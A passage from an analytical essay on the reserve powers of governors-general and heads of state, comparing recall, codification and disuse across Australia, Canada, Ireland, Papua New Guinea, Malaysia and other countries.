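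George V resisted much more over who would exercise McNeill's powers. The chief justice was supposed to take them over during a vacancy, but he first had to swear allegiance to the King and would not do so. De Valera's government then proposed a commission of de Valera and the presiding officers of the two houses. In *Letter from John W. Dulanty to Joseph P. Walshe (Dublin)* (1932), the high commissioner reported Wigram's objections that the head of government was not eligible to act as governor-general and that similar commissions in Britain had no power to dissolve parliament. Wigram thought the King could do nothing until the British and Irish governments had settled their dispute over the oath.

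For more than three weeks, nobody held the governor-general's powers. On 22 November, ministers in Dublin telegraphed de Valera to propose giving them to Domhnall Ua Buachalla, whom they called "our friend" (*Telegram from Seán T. O' Ceallaigh to Eamon de Valera (Geneva)* (1932)). Ua Buachalla was sworn in as governor-general at his brother's house with only a few people present, according to Kildare Libraries' *Governor General*. The Free State abolished the office in December 1936.

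McNeill had not used or threatened to use a reserve power, so de Valera was not escaping a check during a crisis. The replacement is more worrying, because a prime minister who can remove a governor-general can normally also choose the next one. De Valera's ministers chose a friend to hold an office they wanted to end.

### When recall protects the constitution

Papua New Guinea provides the best argument for recall. In January 1990 the deputy prime minister, Ted Diro, broke ranks with the government parties and used opposition votes to have Vincent Eri, the president of his own party, made governor-general. In September 1991 a tribunal found Diro guilty of 81 charges of corruption. The constitution obliged Eri to dismiss him, but Eri refused out of friendship and political loyalty, according to Johns's *Sir Vincent Serei Eri (1936–1993)*. The prime minister, Rabbie Namaliu, started the procedure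 to dismiss Eri, but Eri and Diro both resigned on 1 October.

If the government had been unable to remove Eri, he could have kept a corrupt minister in office. But the procedure that worked against him also made it easy to suspend Ogio in 2011. The cabinet can suspend the governor-general, which makes the Speaker acting governor-general, and either the cabinet or parliament can then dismiss the suspended governor-general. In *PNG Constitution's fatal flaw* (The National, 2013), the legal scholar Christine Stewart argues that three people can therefore control the country: one member to move a motion, another to second it, and a cooperative Speaker. She exaggerates, since motions still need votes, but she is right that the governor-general can do little to check a government with a majority and a friendly Speaker.

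### Why Lang could not recall Game

In August 1931 a London newspaper reported that Jack Lang had demanded the recall of Sir Philip Game and that the dominions secretary, J. H. Thomas, had declined to act. *Dispute with Governor* (Taranaki Daily News, 1931) reports that Lang denied making the request. If he did make it, he had no right to insist, because the 1930 conference had given the power of advice to dominion governments, and New South Wales was a state, not a dominion. Australian states still dealt with the Crown through a British minister, and even the federal government had no say in removing a state governor (Parliament of Australia). Thomas also had little reason to help a premier who wanted to stop paying British bondholders.

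British supervision of the Australian states ended in 1986. Under the *Australia Act 1986* (Federal Register of Legislation, 1985), the governor exercises all the monarch's powers over a state, except the powers to appoint a governor and to end the appointment. The premier now advises the monarch on both (Queensland Department of the Premier and Cabinet). A Queensland governor usually serves five years, but only by convention (Queensland Department of the Premier and Cabinet, *Office of Governor*). Ending British supervision was overdue, because a British minister should not have been deciding who became governor of New South Wales. But a premier in Lang's position could now ask the monarch to remove a governor who was threatening to dismiss him.

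Game's security may help explain his behaviour. He put his objections to Lang in writing, met him and asked for his resignation before dismissing him. Byng, who clashed with Mackenzie King before the 1930 conference, argued openly with him for two days. Kerr, who feared recall, gave no warning. But these are only three men with different temperaments, and fear of recall does not always silence a governor. Twomey recounts that in November 1987 Queensland's governor warned Sir Joh Bjelke-Petersen that he might not get his post back if he resigned to form a new ministry, even though a premier could by then advise a governor's removal.

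### The race to the palace

A governor-general can dismiss a prime minister immediately, but a prime minister who wants the governor-general recalled has to wait for the monarch to act. Twomey calls the Palace's approach "masterly inactivity" and says the Palace disregards the advice of a prime minister who has since been dismissed. She therefore expects the governor-general always to win.

If she is right, a governor-general does not need to act first. He can warn the prime minister, wait for an answer, and still sign the dismissal letter if the prime minister contacts the Palace. But the Palace's delay in acting on a removal request is only a practice, and nobody can promise the governor-general how long it will last. In 1932 George V took a little over three weeks to approve McNeill's departure. Also, once a prime minister has asked for a governor-general's removal, a dismissal looks like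 an attempt to save the governor-general's own job, however good the original reason. A governor-general who has already decided to act can avoid this by giving no warning.

A prime minister who understands the race also has a reason to move early. The best time to replace a governor-general is before any dispute, when the governor-general has no grounds for a dismissal and the Palace has no crisis as a reason to delay. A cautious prime minister would therefore remove an independent-minded governor-general on suspicion alone, or appoint a loyal one to begin with. But an appointee's loyalty is hard to rely on. For a few weeks, Diro's choice of Eri worked as he might have hoped, but Kerr dismissed Whitlam, who had chosen him.

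A governor-general who dismisses a prime minister before being recalled can still lose office, because the prime minister may win the next election and advise the recall again with a new mandate. This makes the governor-general indirectly answerable to voters, but it also gives an official who is supposed to be impartial a personal interest in who wins.

### Monarchs whom nobody can recall

No minister can recall a hereditary monarch. Belgium's ministers suspended Baudouin's powers by declaring him unable to reign, but he had agreed to it. When a monarch does something intolerable, the public usually has to decide whether to keep the monarchy. Victor Emmanuel III handed the Italian throne to his son in May 1946, and his son lost it in the referendum a month later.

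The threat of abolition makes most modern monarchs cautious, but it is a poor way to hold them to account for a single decision. Voters who disliked what Christian X did in 1920 may still have wanted a king. Luxembourg's parliament found a better answer in 2008, when it took away the power Grand Duke Henri had misused but left him in office.

### A president whom the prime minister could dismiss

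In 1999, Australia considered a republic bill that would have let the prime minister remove the president by signing a document, "with effect immediately". The prime minister would then have had 30 days to seek the approval of the House of Representatives, unless there was an election. Even if the House refused, the president would not have returned to office. The 1998 convention that designed the model had wanted a refusal to count as a vote of no confidence in the prime minister. The government left that out, as the NSW Parliament's *Constitutional Monarchy or Republic?* noted. The Referendum Taskforce explained that it was unclear whether such a vote would bring down the whole government or only the prime minister, and that politics should settle the matter each time.

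The taskforce also defended listing no grounds for removal. It argued that the grounds the constitution lists for removing federal judges had raised difficult questions of fact and degree in practice, and that a court should decide such questions rather than a prime minister. It added that the existing rule for governors-general lists no grounds either.

Crowned Republic's *The Second Referendum Model* gives the monarchists' reply, that in no other known republic could a prime minister summarily dismiss the president. The taskforce's comparison does leave out the time the Palace takes to act on a dismissal request, which gives a governor-general time to act first. Under the 1999 model, the president and the prime minister could each have dismissed the other with a signature, and whoever signed first would have removed the other. So a president in Kerr's position would have had a better reason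 than Kerr had for giving no warning.

The vote in the House was a weak safeguard. Whitlam had a majority in November 1975 and would almost certainly have won a vote on removing Kerr. A prime minister without a majority could have avoided the vote by getting an election called within the 30 days, if the acting president agreed.

The model was stronger on replacements. The longest-serving available state governor would have become acting president automatically, so the prime minister could not have picked a friend. A governor whom the same prime minister had already removed as acting president would not have counted as available, which suggests that the drafters anticipated a prime minister who kept dismissing people. A permanent successor would have needed the approval of two-thirds of the members of parliament. De Valera would have found it much harder to install Ua Buachalla under these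 rules. Both houses passed the bill (Parliament of Australia's *Constitution Alteration (Establishment of Republic) 1999* (1999)), but voters rejected it in November 1999 by 55 per cent to 45.

### What would secure tenure cost?

The table gives estimates of what each rule would have meant for McNeill, for Eri, and for Kerr if Whitlam had asked for his removal during the crisis.

| Rule | McNeill, 1932 | Eri, 1991 | Kerr, 1975 |
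|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch acts on the prime minister's advice | Left within two months | Resigned once the procedure began | Probably safe for some weeks |
| Prime minister signs, then the House votes | Out at once | Out at once | Out at once |
| Fixed term, no early removal | Serves to the end | Stays and protects Diro | Stays |
| Two-thirds vote of parliament | Probably stays | Depends on the opposition | Stays |
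| Court must find a breach of duty | Stays | Probably out | Uncertain |

A fixed term gives the most independence, but it would have left nobody able to remove Eri. An ordinary parliamentary vote adds little protection, since a government with a majority can usually win it. A two-thirds vote is safer because the opposition has to agree, though in a crisis the opposition may gain from the governor-general's actions, as Fraser's coalition did in 1975.

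Courts are best suited to cases like Eri's, because he refused to do something the constitution plainly required. A court would struggle with a case like Kerr's, which was about how he used a discretion that no text defines. The judges would also need to have stayed out of the dispute, but two of the High Court's seven judges had advised Kerr. Twomey reports that most Australian judges have since refused to advise governors in a crisis, while Canada's chief justice and other Supreme Court judges still do.

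The best combination is probably a fixed term with early removal only for incapacity or a proven breach of duty. It would have protected McNeill from a quarrel over manners, still removed Eri, and taken away Kerr's excuse for silence. But Gerard Brennan, in Independent Australia's *Pathway to a republic*, pointed out that the threat of removal helps keep a stubborn governor-general following ministers' advice, and that a president with a fixed term would not face it. He therefore thought such a president should be bound by law and not only by convention.

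## Should reserve powers be written down?

Brennan wanted the law to bind an Australian president. In 1936 H. V. Evatt, the judge who criticised Game's dismissal of Lang, had argued that it should bind governors and governors-general too. He reasoned that while the reserve powers remained undefined, an over-cautious governor-general might fail to act when he should, and an over-zealous one might act without reasonable grounds.

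A governor's mistake about these powers can be permanent. In 1932 the governor of Memel, a Baltic territory under Lithuanian rule, dissolved its assembly. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that the dissolution broke the territory's statute but still took effect. Evatt also expected ministers who could not tell what a governor might do to replace him with their own choice before any crisis.

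Evatt wanted each parliament to pass an act setting rules for dismissing ministers and dissolving the house. The act would name the remedies, such as an injunction, that a court could order against a governor who broke the rules. A special tribunal could decide disputed cases, much as an international court already did for disputes between states. Evatt thought an act that referred only generally to convention would be useless. South Africa had passed one in 1934, binding its governor-general to "constitutional conventions" on dismissal and dissolution. Evatt listed a dozen authorities, from Hallam to Laski, and asked which of them the governor-general was supposed to consult.

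The Irish Free State's constitution was closer to what he wanted. Its lower house nominated the head of government, and the governor-general could dissolve that house only on ministers' advice. Ministers who had lost its support could not advise a dissolution. Under these rules, Fraser could not have obtained the 1975 election, because the House voted against him on the afternoon he was appointed. Meighen could not have obtained the 1926 election either.

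### What written rules might cost

According to Davidson, the Canadian scholar Robert Hawkins thinks it impossible to foresee every crisis, and fears that written rules would draw the governor-general into political disputes and bring in the courts. Bowden and MacDonald (2011) argue in *Writing the Unwritten* that conventions exist to serve principles such as democracy, so politicians must be able to adapt a convention that no longer serves its principle. Once parliament turns the convention into law, judges enforce the wording instead. Twomey, in a lecture published by the Parliament of Australia, likewise accepts that complete codification would bring certainty but also inflexibility.

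The objection about unforeseen crises is sound. Fiji's constitution, for example, did not provide for the capture of the cabinet in 2000. But the judges filled the gap with the doctrine of necessity, so a country with a written text is not necessarily helpless when that text fails.

The objection that written rules would draw in the courts has become weaker since Bowden and MacDonald wrote. Judges ruled on prorogations in Britain in 2019 and in Canada in 2025. Neither country had written down when a prime minister may ask for one, so the judges had to work out the legal limits after the event.

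### Australia's attempts

At its 1985 meeting in Brisbane, the Australian Constitutional Convention, which brought together politicians from all levels of government, adopted 18 practices, lettered A to R. Under practice J, the governor-general must grant a dissolution to a prime minister who has the confidence of the House of Representatives. If the House defeats a prime minister who believes that somebody else could form a government with its confidence, practice F requires him to advise the governor-general to send for that person. Under practice M, a prime minister who asks for a dissolution must be able to give an assurance that parliament has approved enough money for the election period, or will do so before the dissolution. Practice N requires the governor-general to follow the prime minister's advice on summoning and proroguing parliament.

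The delegates resolved only that people "should" observe the listed practices as conventions, but Bowden and MacDonald treat the list as a failed constitutional amendment. They point out that under practice F a court might have had to judge a prime minister's political opinion. The prime minister, Bob Hawke, told the delegates that writing the practices down had value even without an amendment, because it would make them better known and more persuasive (Hawke (1985), in *Conventions of the Constitution*). He doubted practice F, since an election may sometimes be preferable even when another leader is available. He also admitted that the list did not cover the dismissal of a prime minister, because "we are still clearly not agreed on this question".

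The delegates had therefore written down what they agreed on and left out the power that had caused the crisis of 1975. Practice N also illustrates the risk that opponents of codification warn about. Legal opinion on prorogation shifted after the Canadian crisis of 2008, and if practice N had been law, Australia would have needed a referendum to change it.

The next attempt did deal with dismissal. In 1987 a majority of the committee advising the Constitutional Commission, a body the government had set up to review the constitution, proposed a code of practice that courts could not enforce. The Constitutional Commission (1988) recommended keeping the monarchy but, according to Davidson, wanted much stricter limits than its committee. It proposed amending the constitution so that the governor-general could use most reserve powers only on ministers' advice, and could not dismiss a prime minister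 unless the House had first resolved that it lacked confidence in the government. Neither proposal went to the 1988 referendum.

The Commission's rule would have stopped Kerr from dismissing Whitlam, and a similar rule in New South Wales would have protected Lang. But a prime minister who has lost his majority can keep parliament from meeting, as happened in Solomon Islands in 1994, and then the house cannot pass the resolution the rule requires. The rule would work only if someone other than the prime minister could summon parliament.

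Republicans have more reason than monarchists to want written rules, because a president elected by voters could claim a mandate to use the powers. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Luo, 2022) examines a model that the Australian Republic Movement published that January. Voters would elect a head of state every five years from candidates nominated by the federal, state and territory parliaments. The constitution would list the head of state's reserve powers, which would be narrower than the governor-general's, and according to Davidson the model is meant to extinguish any unlisted ones. Luo notes that the cut in powers attracted little discussion, unlike the method of election.

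### Giving the decision to parliament

Some reformers would give the decision to parliament instead of writing rules for a governor-general to apply. Kirkpatrick (2019) proposes this for New Zealand in *To Dismiss, or Not to Dismiss?*, arguing that the country's flexible constitution works in ordinary times because voters and parliament hold politicians to account. In a crisis, however, it can leave the decision to a governor-general who answers to neither. Kirkpatrick would therefore have parliament appoint and dismiss prime ministers, with no independent role for the governor-general, and prefers this to a list of grounds for dismissal that judges would enforce. The plan suits a parliament with one house, but like the Australian Commission's plan, it needs a way for members to meet when the prime minister does not want them to.

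Britain also tried written rules for early elections. Under the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011, an early election required either a two-thirds vote of all members of the House of Commons or a vote of no confidence, followed by 14 days in which no government won the House's confidence. In 2019 the Commons refused Boris Johnson an election three times. He then got one through a special act, which needed only an ordinary majority. The Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Act 2022 returned the power to dissolve Parliament to the monarch and barred courts from questioning its use.

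The British experiment shows that a two-thirds rule has little effect where an ordinary majority can pass an act to avoid it. The 2022 Act did not include the tests for refusing an election that Lascelles had set out in a 1950 letter to a newspaper. If a British prime minister now makes an improper request for a dissolution, only the monarch can stop it, and the monarch would have to rely on that letter.

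Sweden's arrangement has lasted much longer. Under its 1974 Instrument of Government, the king does not appoint ministers, sign laws or dissolve parliament. The speaker consults the party leaders and proposes a prime minister, and the proposal passes unless more than half of all members vote against it. After four failed proposals, Sweden must hold a new election. When the 2018 election produced no clear majority, parliament rejected two proposals and took about four months to accept a third, but the king did not have to choose anyone.

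A speaker is a politician, and in both Tuvalu and Papua New Guinea the speaker took a side. Sweden limits the harm a partisan speaker can do, because members vote on each prime minister the speaker proposes and an election follows automatically if they keep refusing. Sweden's success is good evidence that a parliamentary monarchy can form governments without reserve powers. It is weaker evidence about a deadlock between two houses, like Australia's in 1975, because Sweden's parliament has only one.

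### Malaysia's written discretion

Malaysia's constitution lists the choices it leaves to the king, the Yang di-Pertuan Agong. The nine hereditary state rulers elect him from among themselves for a five-year term. Under Article 40 he may use his own discretion in appointing a prime minister and in refusing to dissolve parliament. Otherwise he generally acts on advice.

A dispute in late 2026 tested the limits of that list. Anthony Loke, the transport minister and secretary-general of the Democratic Action Party, announced in September that he would resign. He was protesting against the house arrest of the former prime minister Najib Razak, which followed a conditional royal pardon (CNA, *Malaysia's king orders Anthony Loke to continue as transport minister*, 2026). On 10 November he left the cabinet with immediate effect (Abu Bakar, *Loke letak jawatan Kabinet berkuat kuasa serta-merta*,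 2026). The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said he found this hard to accept and asked Loke to return to work (AsiaOne, *Resignation or not, Anwar tells Anthony Loke to show up*, 2026). On 2 December Anwar announced that the king, Sultan Ibrahim, had ordered Loke to stay in his post.

Malaysia's constitution gives the king no power to refuse a minister's resignation. Kamarulzaman (2026), in *What does Constitution say about Loke resigning, PM, Agong's say in it?*, quotes Article 43(5), under which the king may revoke a minister's appointment on the prime minister's advice, "but any minister may resign his office". Lim Wei Jiet, a lawyer, told Kamarulzaman that a resignation takes effect at once and needs nobody's approval.

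The order still had political effects. An analyst quoted in Rao's *Titah Agong buka ruang DAP elak dilema berkait jawatan Loke, kata penganalisis* (2026) thought it gave the DAP a way out of its dilemma over Loke's post, because rival coalitions could not criticise him without seeming to defy the king. In *Principle vs pragmatism*, Maidin (2026) blamed Anwar for turning a simple resignation into a constitutional issue.

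Malaysia's written list of powers settled the legal question within a day, which Australian lawyers could not do in 1975. But the king's influence over Loke came from his standing, which no list of powers limits. The order also helped the prime minister, who had failed to persuade Loke himself. A written text does little to protect a head of state from a government that wants to use his authority.

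### Hicks's rule

The Canadian political scientist Bruce Hicks thinks conventions, however carefully worded, cannot guide the reserve powers well. Canada's Supreme Court has held that a convention exists only if the people it affects accept it as binding, but a governor-general uses personal discretion only when those people disagree. Even the 35 scholars who signed an open letter about the 2008 crisis could not agree whether a governor-general should prefer another government to a new election for six or nine months after the last one.

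Hicks (2009), in *Guiding the Governor General's Prerogatives*, therefore proposes a rule about outcomes. The governor-general should choose the course that leaves elected members as many options as possible, and should announce this rule in advance. Hicks took the idea from the speaker's casting vote. When members tie, the speaker by custom votes to keep the question open so that the house can decide it later, and gives reasons. Party whips can predict that vote and plan around it, and Hicks wants them to be able to predict the governor-general's decisions too.

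He applied the rule to Harper's request of 2008 by listing the outcomes that each of Jean's choices would have left open:

| Jean's choice | Outcomes left open, according to Hicks |
|---|---|
| Prorogue parliament | Government continues, confidence motion, government resigns, coalition government, opposition government, election |
| Refuse to prorogue | Confidence motion, government resigns, coalition government, election |
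| Dissolve parliament | Government continues, election |

On this count, Jean was right to prorogue Parliament, because she left the decision to elected politicians. *Policy Options*, a Canadian magazine, praised her for the same reason.

The count is not convincing. Hicks lists "government continues" only where Jean prorogues or dissolves, but Harper's government would also have continued if she had refused and it had won the vote. That was unlikely in December, but a list of possibilities should include it. More importantly, the prorogation stopped members from voting on the government that week, which most of them wanted to do. A speaker's casting vote keeps a question before the house, whereas Jean's decision removed the question from the House for seven weeks. Hicks's wording allows the rule to be about what members can do, which favours refusal, or about which governments might eventually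 emerge, which favours prorogation. The rule therefore gives no clear answer in the case he designed it for.

The rule works better for 1926. When King asked for an election, Byng could keep the matter before the House by refusing and letting Meighen try to govern, which the rule plainly favours. Hicks also approves of Byng's later decision, saying that Byng granted an election only once parliament had proved dysfunctional. Hicks writes that this took months, but Byng granted Meighen the election four days after refusing King. The rule arguably supports Hardie Boys's view that Byng should have sent for King again, since King could then have chosen between facing the House and asking for an election. Hicks does not say how a governor-general should recognise a dysfunctional parliament.

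Hicks did not apply the rule to 1975. Davidson does so tentatively, suggesting that it might have slowed Kerr down and put more public pressure on the politicians to settle. On 11 November the rule seems to clearly favour waiting, because the Senate could still have passed the budget, Whitlam could have called an election, and the two sides could have agreed on a date in the following year. The rule also favours warning Whitlam over surprising him, because a warning would have left him one more choice.

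But if Kerr had waited much longer, an election before Christmas would have been impossible. The rule gives a governor-general no way to compare an option that is about to expire with one that would stay open. The rule is also unclear about whose options count when the two houses disagree, since leaving senators free to block the budget kept the government from governing.

The rule does not help in a case like Lang's, where ministers were accused of breaking the law and the house was free to vote at any time.

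### Davidson's code

Davidson would put Hicks's rule in a Governor-General's Code of Practice, reviving the committee's 1987 idea. Parliament would approve the code, perhaps by a two-thirds majority to ensure support from both main parties, and each governor-general would publicly commit to it on taking office. It would not bind the governor-general, and courts could not enforce it. The code could also require the governor-general to give written reasons for any use of a reserve power. Patrick Monahan, a Canadian constitutional lawyer, raised that possibility before a House of Commons committee but doubted that anyone could list the right principles in advance (openparliament.ca).

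In Australia, a code of the reserve powers would be far easier to achieve than a constitutional amendment, because voters have approved only eight of 45 proposals to change the constitution. A code would also give governors-general, most of whom are not lawyers, something to consult. Davidson admits that parliament could easily amend the code. He adds that the code might increase the governor-general's power by exposing a prime minister's manoeuvres to debate for longer.

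Other countries' experience suggests that a code must be public and well known. New Zealand's Cabinet Manual, a government handbook that describes the conventions, was an internal document until the country prepared to change its voting system in 1996. Prime ministers can now read in it that the governor-general will grant an election as long as the government appears to have the confidence of the House. Canada also had an official manual, dating from 1968, with guidance on prorogation, but Bowden and MacDonald found that few of the politicians, journalists and scholars who argued about the 2008 prorogation seemed to know it existed.

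Davidson's claim that nobody could defend unpredictable decisions as being in the national interest is too strong, because a prime minister who knows exactly how a governor-general will respond can exploit that knowledge. If Jean had announced in October 2008 that she would always grant a short prorogation to keep options open, Harper could have counted on one. Davidson also cites experiments in which people choosing between uncertain options avoided those whose results varied widely, but these are weak evidence about party leaders, who sometimes gain from other people's uncertainty.

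The case for predictability is much stronger for procedure than for results. A governor-general can promise to warn a prime minister in writing before dismissing him, to let the house meet, and to publish reasons, without revealing what the decision will be. These promises can be made without foreseeing the crisis, which answers the main objection to Evatt, and they don't need a judge to enforce them. Such a code would be more useful than Hicks's rule alone. If Kerr had accepted one in July 1974, he could still have dismissed Whitlam, but Whitlam would have expected a warning, and Kerr would have had to break a public promise to withhold it.

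## Do powers kept only for emergencies stay usable?

A promise to warn a prime minister matters only if the governor-general could still act on the warning. Australia's governors-general have rarely had to show that they could. Davidson notes that they last used a reserve power in 1975, and before that in 1909, when Lord Dudley refused a prime minister's request for an election.

A power may be usable in law because nobody has repealed it, politically because people will accept its use, or in practice because the holder can make it work when it is needed. It can be usable in one of these senses but not another. The Danish constitution still lets the king dismiss a prime minister with a minister's countersignature, but few Danes would accept it if he dismissed one who had a majority. In Fiji in 1987, Ganilau was commander-in-chief and the judges supported him, but the soldiers ignored his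 order.

### Does a power lapse if nobody uses it?

English courts have generally not recognised desuetude, the lapse of a legal rule through long disuse. In 1818 a man accused of murder claimed the right to trial by combat against his accuser, which had been obsolete for generations. The judges held that he had this right because parliament had never abolished it. Parliament did so the next year.

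The legal scholar Richard Albert thinks parts of a constitution can lapse, which he calls constitutional desuetude (Albert, 2019, *Los métodos de la reforma informal*). The text stays the same but no longer binds politicians, because their predecessors deliberately left it unused and publicly rejected it. *Original Powers* (Dalwood, 2024) explains that Albert's test also requires a long period of disuse. Under this test, a power that nobody has had reason to use has not lapsed.

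Albert's main example is Canada's disallowance power. A province's lieutenant-governor must send each new provincial law to the governor-general, and the federal cabinet then has a year to annul it. The governor-general uses this power on the cabinet's advice, so it is not a reserve power, but it is a good test of how disuse affects a power because Canada's Supreme Court has discussed it several times.

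Canadian federal governments have disallowed 112 provincial laws, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Disallowance*. Dalwood gives 121, but that article's figures for each period add up to 112. According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Reservation and Disallowance*, federal governments rarely used the power after 1911 but revived it after Alberta elected a radical government in 1935. The last law they disallowed, in 1943, was an Alberta act against selling land to "enemy aliens" or Hutterites, a Christian community.

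In 1938 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the federal power to disallow provincial laws "remains in full vigour". In 1981 it said that disallowance was still open in law but had "fallen into disuse", and in 1986 it said that courts had become the umpires of the federal system instead. The 1981 judges also rejected the argument that a convention can become law over time. So if disuse creates only a convention, it cannot remove a legal power, however long the disuse lasts.

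It is unclear whether anyone would accept a disallowance today. Provincial governments say the power is obsolete, but federal governments have consistently disagreed. In 1975 Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau said he would use it only in rare cases. A Senate committee called it "incompatible with a genuine federation" in 1980, and Peter Hogg, who later advised Jean, thought convention had probably nullified it.

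Dalwood objects that Albert's third condition has not been met. In 1971 Trudeau offered to abolish disallowance if the provinces accepted a charter of rights. Ten years later the provinces insisted on a notwithstanding clause, which lets a legislature override some of those rights, and Trudeau withdrew the offer. The politicians had therefore discussed abolishing the power and chosen to keep it. This is a good answer to the claim that they had repudiated it, but Dalwood goes too far in concluding that disallowance must keep its force as long as the notwithstanding clause does. Leaving the power in the text does not show that the negotiators expected anyone to use it.

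Dalwood also objects that a written provision never becomes obsolete, because people can always appeal to it against current practice. The provision does remain available as an argument, but a cabinet that annulled a provincial law would also need the province's officials to stop applying the law and voters to tolerate the decision.

Some Canadians called for disallowance in 2019, when Quebec banned some public employees from wearing religious symbols at work, but Ottawa did not act within the one-year limit. According to *SCC rules Quebec's Bill 21 is valid* (Mach, 2026), the Supreme Court upheld the law in November 2026 and left legislatures few limits on using the notwithstanding clause, although courts may still issue declarations in such cases. The ruling weakens Albert's argument that courts have filled the gap left by disallowance, because they can now do little about a law protected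 by the clause. It may lead to more calls for the cabinet to annul such laws, though it is too late to disallow the 2019 one.

The history of the notwithstanding clause also shows the risk of declaring a power dead. In 1981 the justice minister, Jean Chrétien, expected legislatures to use it only in uncontroversial cases, if at all. Albert's *The Reincarnation of the Notwithstanding Clause* placed it in a "constitutional purgatory" between illegitimacy and desuetude. Teachers' organisations now complain that provinces use it to end labour disputes more often than ever, according to Global News' *Canadian teachers’ groups condemn use of notwithstanding clause*. Unlike a governor-general, however, the premiers who revived it can defend themselves at an election.

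### What the cases have in common

The table covers eight cases in which a head of state acted alone. The gaps are approximate, because no two crises are quite alike.

| Case | Years since a comparable use | What the holder knew | Who had to obey | What happened to the holder | Used again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1920 | At least 19 | The government had a majority | Officials and, in effect, the unions | Kept the throne, gave up politics | No |
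| Canada, 1926 | 59, none since federation | A censure was pending and Meighen might be able to govern | Nobody, since Byng only declined to sign | Left that autumn at the end of his term | Not federally |
| New South Wales, 1932 | 76, none since self-government | Lang would not withdraw the circular | Lang and state officials | Served until 1935 | Not in the state, but federally in 1975 |
| Italy, 1943 | 21, since the king appointed Mussolini | Army leaders were ready to make the arrest | Army and carabinieri | Gave up the throne in 1946 | No, Italy became a republic |
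| Australia, 1975 | 23 since Victoria, 43 since Game | Money was running out and two judges agreed with him | Whitlam, officials and, for supply, the Senate | Announced his resignation in 1977 | No |
| Spain, 1981 | No precedent under the 1978 constitution | Where most commanders stood, after hours of calls | Regional commanders | Reigned until 2014 | No |
| Fiji, 1987 | 17, none since independence | Soldiers held the cabinet and ignored his orders | The army | Resigned, later became president | No, Fiji became a republic |
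| Tuvalu, 2013 | No known use, but a court had upheld the power 10 years earlier | The opposition had eight of 15 seats | Members and the Speaker | Stayed in office until 2019 | The 2023 constitution keeps the power |

The uses of reserve powers after the longest gaps did not go worst, as they should have if disuse weakened a power. Game dismissed Lang although no governor of New South Wales had ever dismissed a premier, and Lang left office. Kerr also succeeded, although no governor-general had ever dismissed an Australian prime minister. Christian X acted after a much shorter gap and had to back down within a week.

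The holder's success depended on whose cooperation he needed. Byng could refuse an election without anyone's help because Parliament could not be dissolved without his signature. Game needed officials to take orders from a new premier, which they had good reason to do. Juan Carlos and Ganilau needed soldiers to obey, and only the king had any personal authority over them. So in practice, a power to refuse should survive disuse better than a power to command.

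The long gap before 1975 mainly affected what people expected. Whitlam did not believe Kerr would act, and Twomey thinks Kerr had probably not worked out how parliament would respond. People who have never seen a power used may know it exists and still be unprepared for its use.

### Does a bitter dispute do more damage?

The rival account holds that a contested use makes the power harder to use again, because later holders see the damage that followed. No Canadian governor-general has refused an election since 1926, no Danish monarch has dismissed a government against its will since 1920, and no Australian governor-general has dismissed a prime minister since 1975. Léger applied the argument to individual holders, comparing them to a bee that can sting only once. The comparison fits Kerr, who announced his resignation twenty months after the 1975 dismissal, but not Game, who stayed in office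 for more than two and a half years after using the power, or Italeli, who stayed for six.

Game's dismissal of Lang does not fit this account well. It was as bitter as any case in the table, yet the governor of Victoria forced out a premier in 1952 and Kerr dismissed Whitlam in 1975. A contested use that succeeds can set a precedent. Denmark's king failed, and politicians afterwards treated the matter as closed. In Luxembourg, parliament amended the constitution to end Henri's power over laws, so that power is unusable in law as well as in practice.

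A long gap after a dispute is also hard to interpret, because there may have been no occasion to use the power. The Australian Senate has not refused a federal government supply since 1975, so no later governor-general has faced Kerr's problem. In Canada, Clarkson was prepared to refuse an early election in 2004, 78 years after Byng. Most of the scholars who answered Wheeldon's survey thought that Jean could have refused the 2008 prorogation. Clarkson's readiness and the scholars' view both imply that Byng's refusal had not destroyed the power.

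Neither account explains the record on its own. Disuse seems to matter most when another institution has taken over the power's function. Canadian courts took over most of the work of disallowance, and in Denmark votes of no confidence made royal dismissals unnecessary. No other institution has taken over the task of dealing with a prime minister who has lost the house and won't let it meet, which is probably why lawyers in many countries still take the reserve powers seriously. This is an inference from a handful of cases, and one well-judged or disastrous use could change it.

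Lawyers can also revive an old power quickly when they need it. No British monarch had refused royal assent since 1708, but in 2019 respected lawyers argued that ministers could advise the Queen to do so. In 1961, Saskatchewan's lieutenant-governor used a power that Canadian provinces had thought was finished when he reserved a bill on mining contracts, leaving the federal cabinet to decide whether it became law. The reservation took legal effect, but the cabinet approved the bill, and the lieutenant-governor had misjudged what his superiors would accept.

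### Does an unused power restrain ministers?

Defenders of the reserve powers say that how often the powers are used is a poor measure of their effect. Davidson suggests that their existence may lead a prime minister or premier to behave more moderately, though "to an unknown extent". Charteris told Kerr much the same in November 1975. The argument is plausible, since a prime minister who knows that the governor-general will refuse a prorogation has little to gain from asking and may lose face.

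Unlike Whitlam, politicians since 1975 have had good reason to believe that a governor-general might use the reserve powers. Dreyfus (2025), a Labor member of parliament and former attorney-general, said in a lecture that the constitution still permits "a hostile Senate and gormless Governor-General" to repeat the events of 1975. Dreyfus does not want to strengthen the power, so the warning is better evidence than a monarchist's would be that politicians still believe it could be used.

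Deterrence is hard to observe because when it works, nothing happens. A prime minister who drops a plan seldom announces it, and may have dropped it because of voters, colleagues or the courts. The governor-general's warning to Turnbull about prorogation became public only because Turnbull wrote a memoir. The threat of dismissal may also lead ministers to appoint a compliant governor-general rather than behave better, and anyone who only counted dismissals would mistake that for successful restraint.

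### Two crises without a dismissal

In 1987, the party of Sir Joh Bjelke-Petersen, premier of Queensland for 19 years, turned against him. In late November he tried to remake his ministry, but the governor, Sir Walter Campbell, warned him against resigning in order to do so. The party elected Mike Ahern as leader on 26 November, but Bjelke-Petersen refused to resign as premier. Campbell, a former chief justice, did not dismiss him, and Bjelke-Petersen resigned on 1 December.

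Campbell's patience worked, though it carried some risk, since for five days the state had a premier whom his own party had rejected. The warning may have mattered more than any formal act, because it denied the premier the easiest way to remove his opponents from cabinet. But he would probably have fallen soon even without the warning, since his party had already abandoned him.

In August 2018 Peter Dutton, a senior minister, challenged Malcolm Turnbull for the leadership of Australia's governing Liberal Party. Some lawyers thought Dutton's business interests disqualified him from parliament, because the constitution bars members with certain financial interests in agreements with the public service. On 23 August the House voted by 69 to 68 against sending the question to the High Court. The next day the solicitor-general advised that Dutton was probably eligible, but said he did not have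 all the facts.

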